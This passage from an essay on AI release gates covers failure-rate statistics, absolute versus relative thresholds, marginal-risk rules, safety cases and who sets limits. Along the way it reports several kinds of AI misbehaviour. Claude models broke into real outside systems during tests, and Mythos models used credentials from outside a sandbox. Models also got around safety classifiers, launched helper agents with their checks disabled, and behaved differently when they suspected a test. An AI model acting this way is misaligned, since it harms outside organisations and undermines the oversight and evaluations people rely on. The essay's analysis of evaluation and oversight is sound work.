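| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

Relative tests no longer take fewer trials than absolute ones when failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000. A developer needs about 185,000 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that someone notices every failure. If a developer runs 300 prompts 100 times each, and failures depend almost entirely on the prompt, the evidence is closer to 300 trials than 30,000, so the bound is about 1%. If the reviewers catch only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

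The trials also have to include situations in which the model could fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and later found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

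Four cases in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. The first rate is much lower because it includes many transcripts in which the model had little opportunity to break into anything; only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed signs of internet access. Neither rate measures how often a released model would do this, since all four cases came from one partner's tests, in which a mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

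### A 3.1% failure rate as an improvement and as a level

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low.

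The rate is one scenario in 32, which is 310 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. It is 92% lower than Mythos 5's rate but only slightly different from Opus 5.5's, and confirming a difference that small would take around 100,000 scenarios for each model.

Mythos 5 is also a low standard for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute gave it a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A release gate that required a new model only to be no worse than Mythos 5 would allow the same behaviour. This is the best argument for an absolute gate, which doesn't loosen when the previous model was bad.

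The test gave the model unusually easy opportunities, so 3.1% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. If an agent meets such an opportunity in one task in 1,000, it would misuse it in about one task in 32,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. If it meets one in every 100 tasks, the rate is about 1 in 3,200, which is over the limit. Checking a model against an absolute limit therefore requires an estimate of how common these opportunities are, but comparing it with Mythos 5 doesn't require one, because both models faced the same weakened sandbox.

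Monitoring a model's use inside the company gives more direct evidence. Anthropic found the previous version, Mythos 5.1, working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure comes from real work, but it includes only what the monitors caught. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million completions.

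Both kinds of gate become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic used a judge and tools that read a model's internal activity to estimate how often this suspicion affected a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the suspicion changes behaviour, or in which direction.

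Suppose two models each misbehave in 5% of cases when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the first suspects a test in 36% of trials and the second in 43%, their measured rates of misbehavior are 3.2% and 2.85%. The second model's rate is 11% lower, although both would misbehave equally often in use. The error doesn't cancel when the models are compared because it is larger for the second, and running more trials of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

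### When rivals' releases set the standard

Some developers have also reserved the right to judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what already exists. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly allowed it to lower its safeguards, on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

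The argument makes most sense for misuse. If 1,000 people want help with an attack and 990 of them can already get equally good help from a rival's model, a second model helps at most ten more. Withholding it protects few people and deprives everyone else of a useful product.

Judging a model by comparison with its rivals works much less well for accidents. If a rival's agents break into hospital computers, a second company's agents that do the same add to the damage. A developer therefore shouldn't use a rival's poor record to excuse its own model's misbehaviour, even if the two models are equally bad.

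A marginal-risk rule also lets the least careful developer set the standard. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn. But if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard meets that condition. The only remaining check is the judgment that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, which requires an estimate of absolute risk.

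### Capability thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold doesn't depend on how a model compares with its rivals or its predecessor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI responded by strengthening its monitoring and security. A model that reaches such a threshold needs stronger safeguards, but the developer doesn't have to abandon it.

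The safeguards can then determine who gets the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

A threshold is unclear unless it specifies what result would cross it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its second threshold for biological weapons. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. If nobody states that number in advance, each result can look like a modest step from the last, and the model is in effect judged against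 its predecessor instead of an absolute level.

The rule also has to specify what the developer must show when estimates are uncertain. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was below its threshold for automating AI research, and one reason it gave was that its internal measures didn't show a sustained twofold speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated a speed-up inside Anthropic of about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3. That estimate doesn't trigger the rule if the developer has to act only once the speed-up is shown to be above two, but it does if the developer has to act unless it can show that the speed-up is below two. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 should have triggered the rule.

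When no single number measures the danger, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

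OpenAI has since added safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Letting staff use a model first gives the developer more trials before release, although staff may not use it as the public would.

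Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If these phrases mean 1% and 60%, the remaining risk is 0.4%, but if "very unlikely" means 5%, the remaining risk is 2%. A reader can't compare the risk with a numerical limit without knowing roughly what probability "very unlikely" stands for.

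The first of these claims is supported partly by Anthropic's experience with its earlier models, so a safety case can rest partly on a comparison with them. This comparison is reasonable evidence while new models resemble old ones, but the same report lists possible sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

### Why average reward is a poor gate

One average from a well-calibrated reward model can't adequately replace all these tests, because an average can hide failures on one kind of prompt, as it can with a calibrated cutoff. Suppose a model is 99.9% reliable on nine tenths of prompts and 90.9% reliable on the rest, which are medical. It would pass a gate that requires an average of 99%, even though it gives an unacceptable answer to about one medical question in eleven.

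The average also counts a clumsy summary and a fatal drug dose as equal failures. Giving the fatal dose a much lower reward fixes this in principle, but then the average depends on events that the test may not contain. Suppose an ordinary answer gets a reward of 1, and one answer in 10,000 is a disaster with a reward of −10,000. The true average is about 0. A test on 5,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no disaster, which gives an average of 1. With one disaster, the average is about −1. Separate limits on each serious kind of failure are easier to check, and good answers elsewhere can't offset those failures.

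### Who sets the bound

For now, developers mostly set their own thresholds. According to the August risk report, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, since early ones were partly guesses. But a threshold limits a company less if the company can move it when a model gets close.

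OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), committee chair Zico Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. This shows that the committee has used its authority, but not what failure rate it would accept.

Outside assessors can check the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are examining its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Assessors vary in how independent they are. METR wrote its summary of Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. An assessor can confirm that a model meets a limit without agreeing that the limit is strict enough.

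OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. The California law makes large developers publish the thresholds they use, but leaves the choice to them. OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements based on capability and has supported California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors.

Legislators would still have to choose a maximum failure rate, and the right one depends on how many people a failure can reach. With 10 million risky requests a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows 1,000 failures. That may be acceptable for bad restaurant advice but intolerable for instructions that help someone make a weapon. Most of the people harmed would work for neither the developer nor its assessors, which is a strong reason to let a public authority set the limit for the most serious failures.
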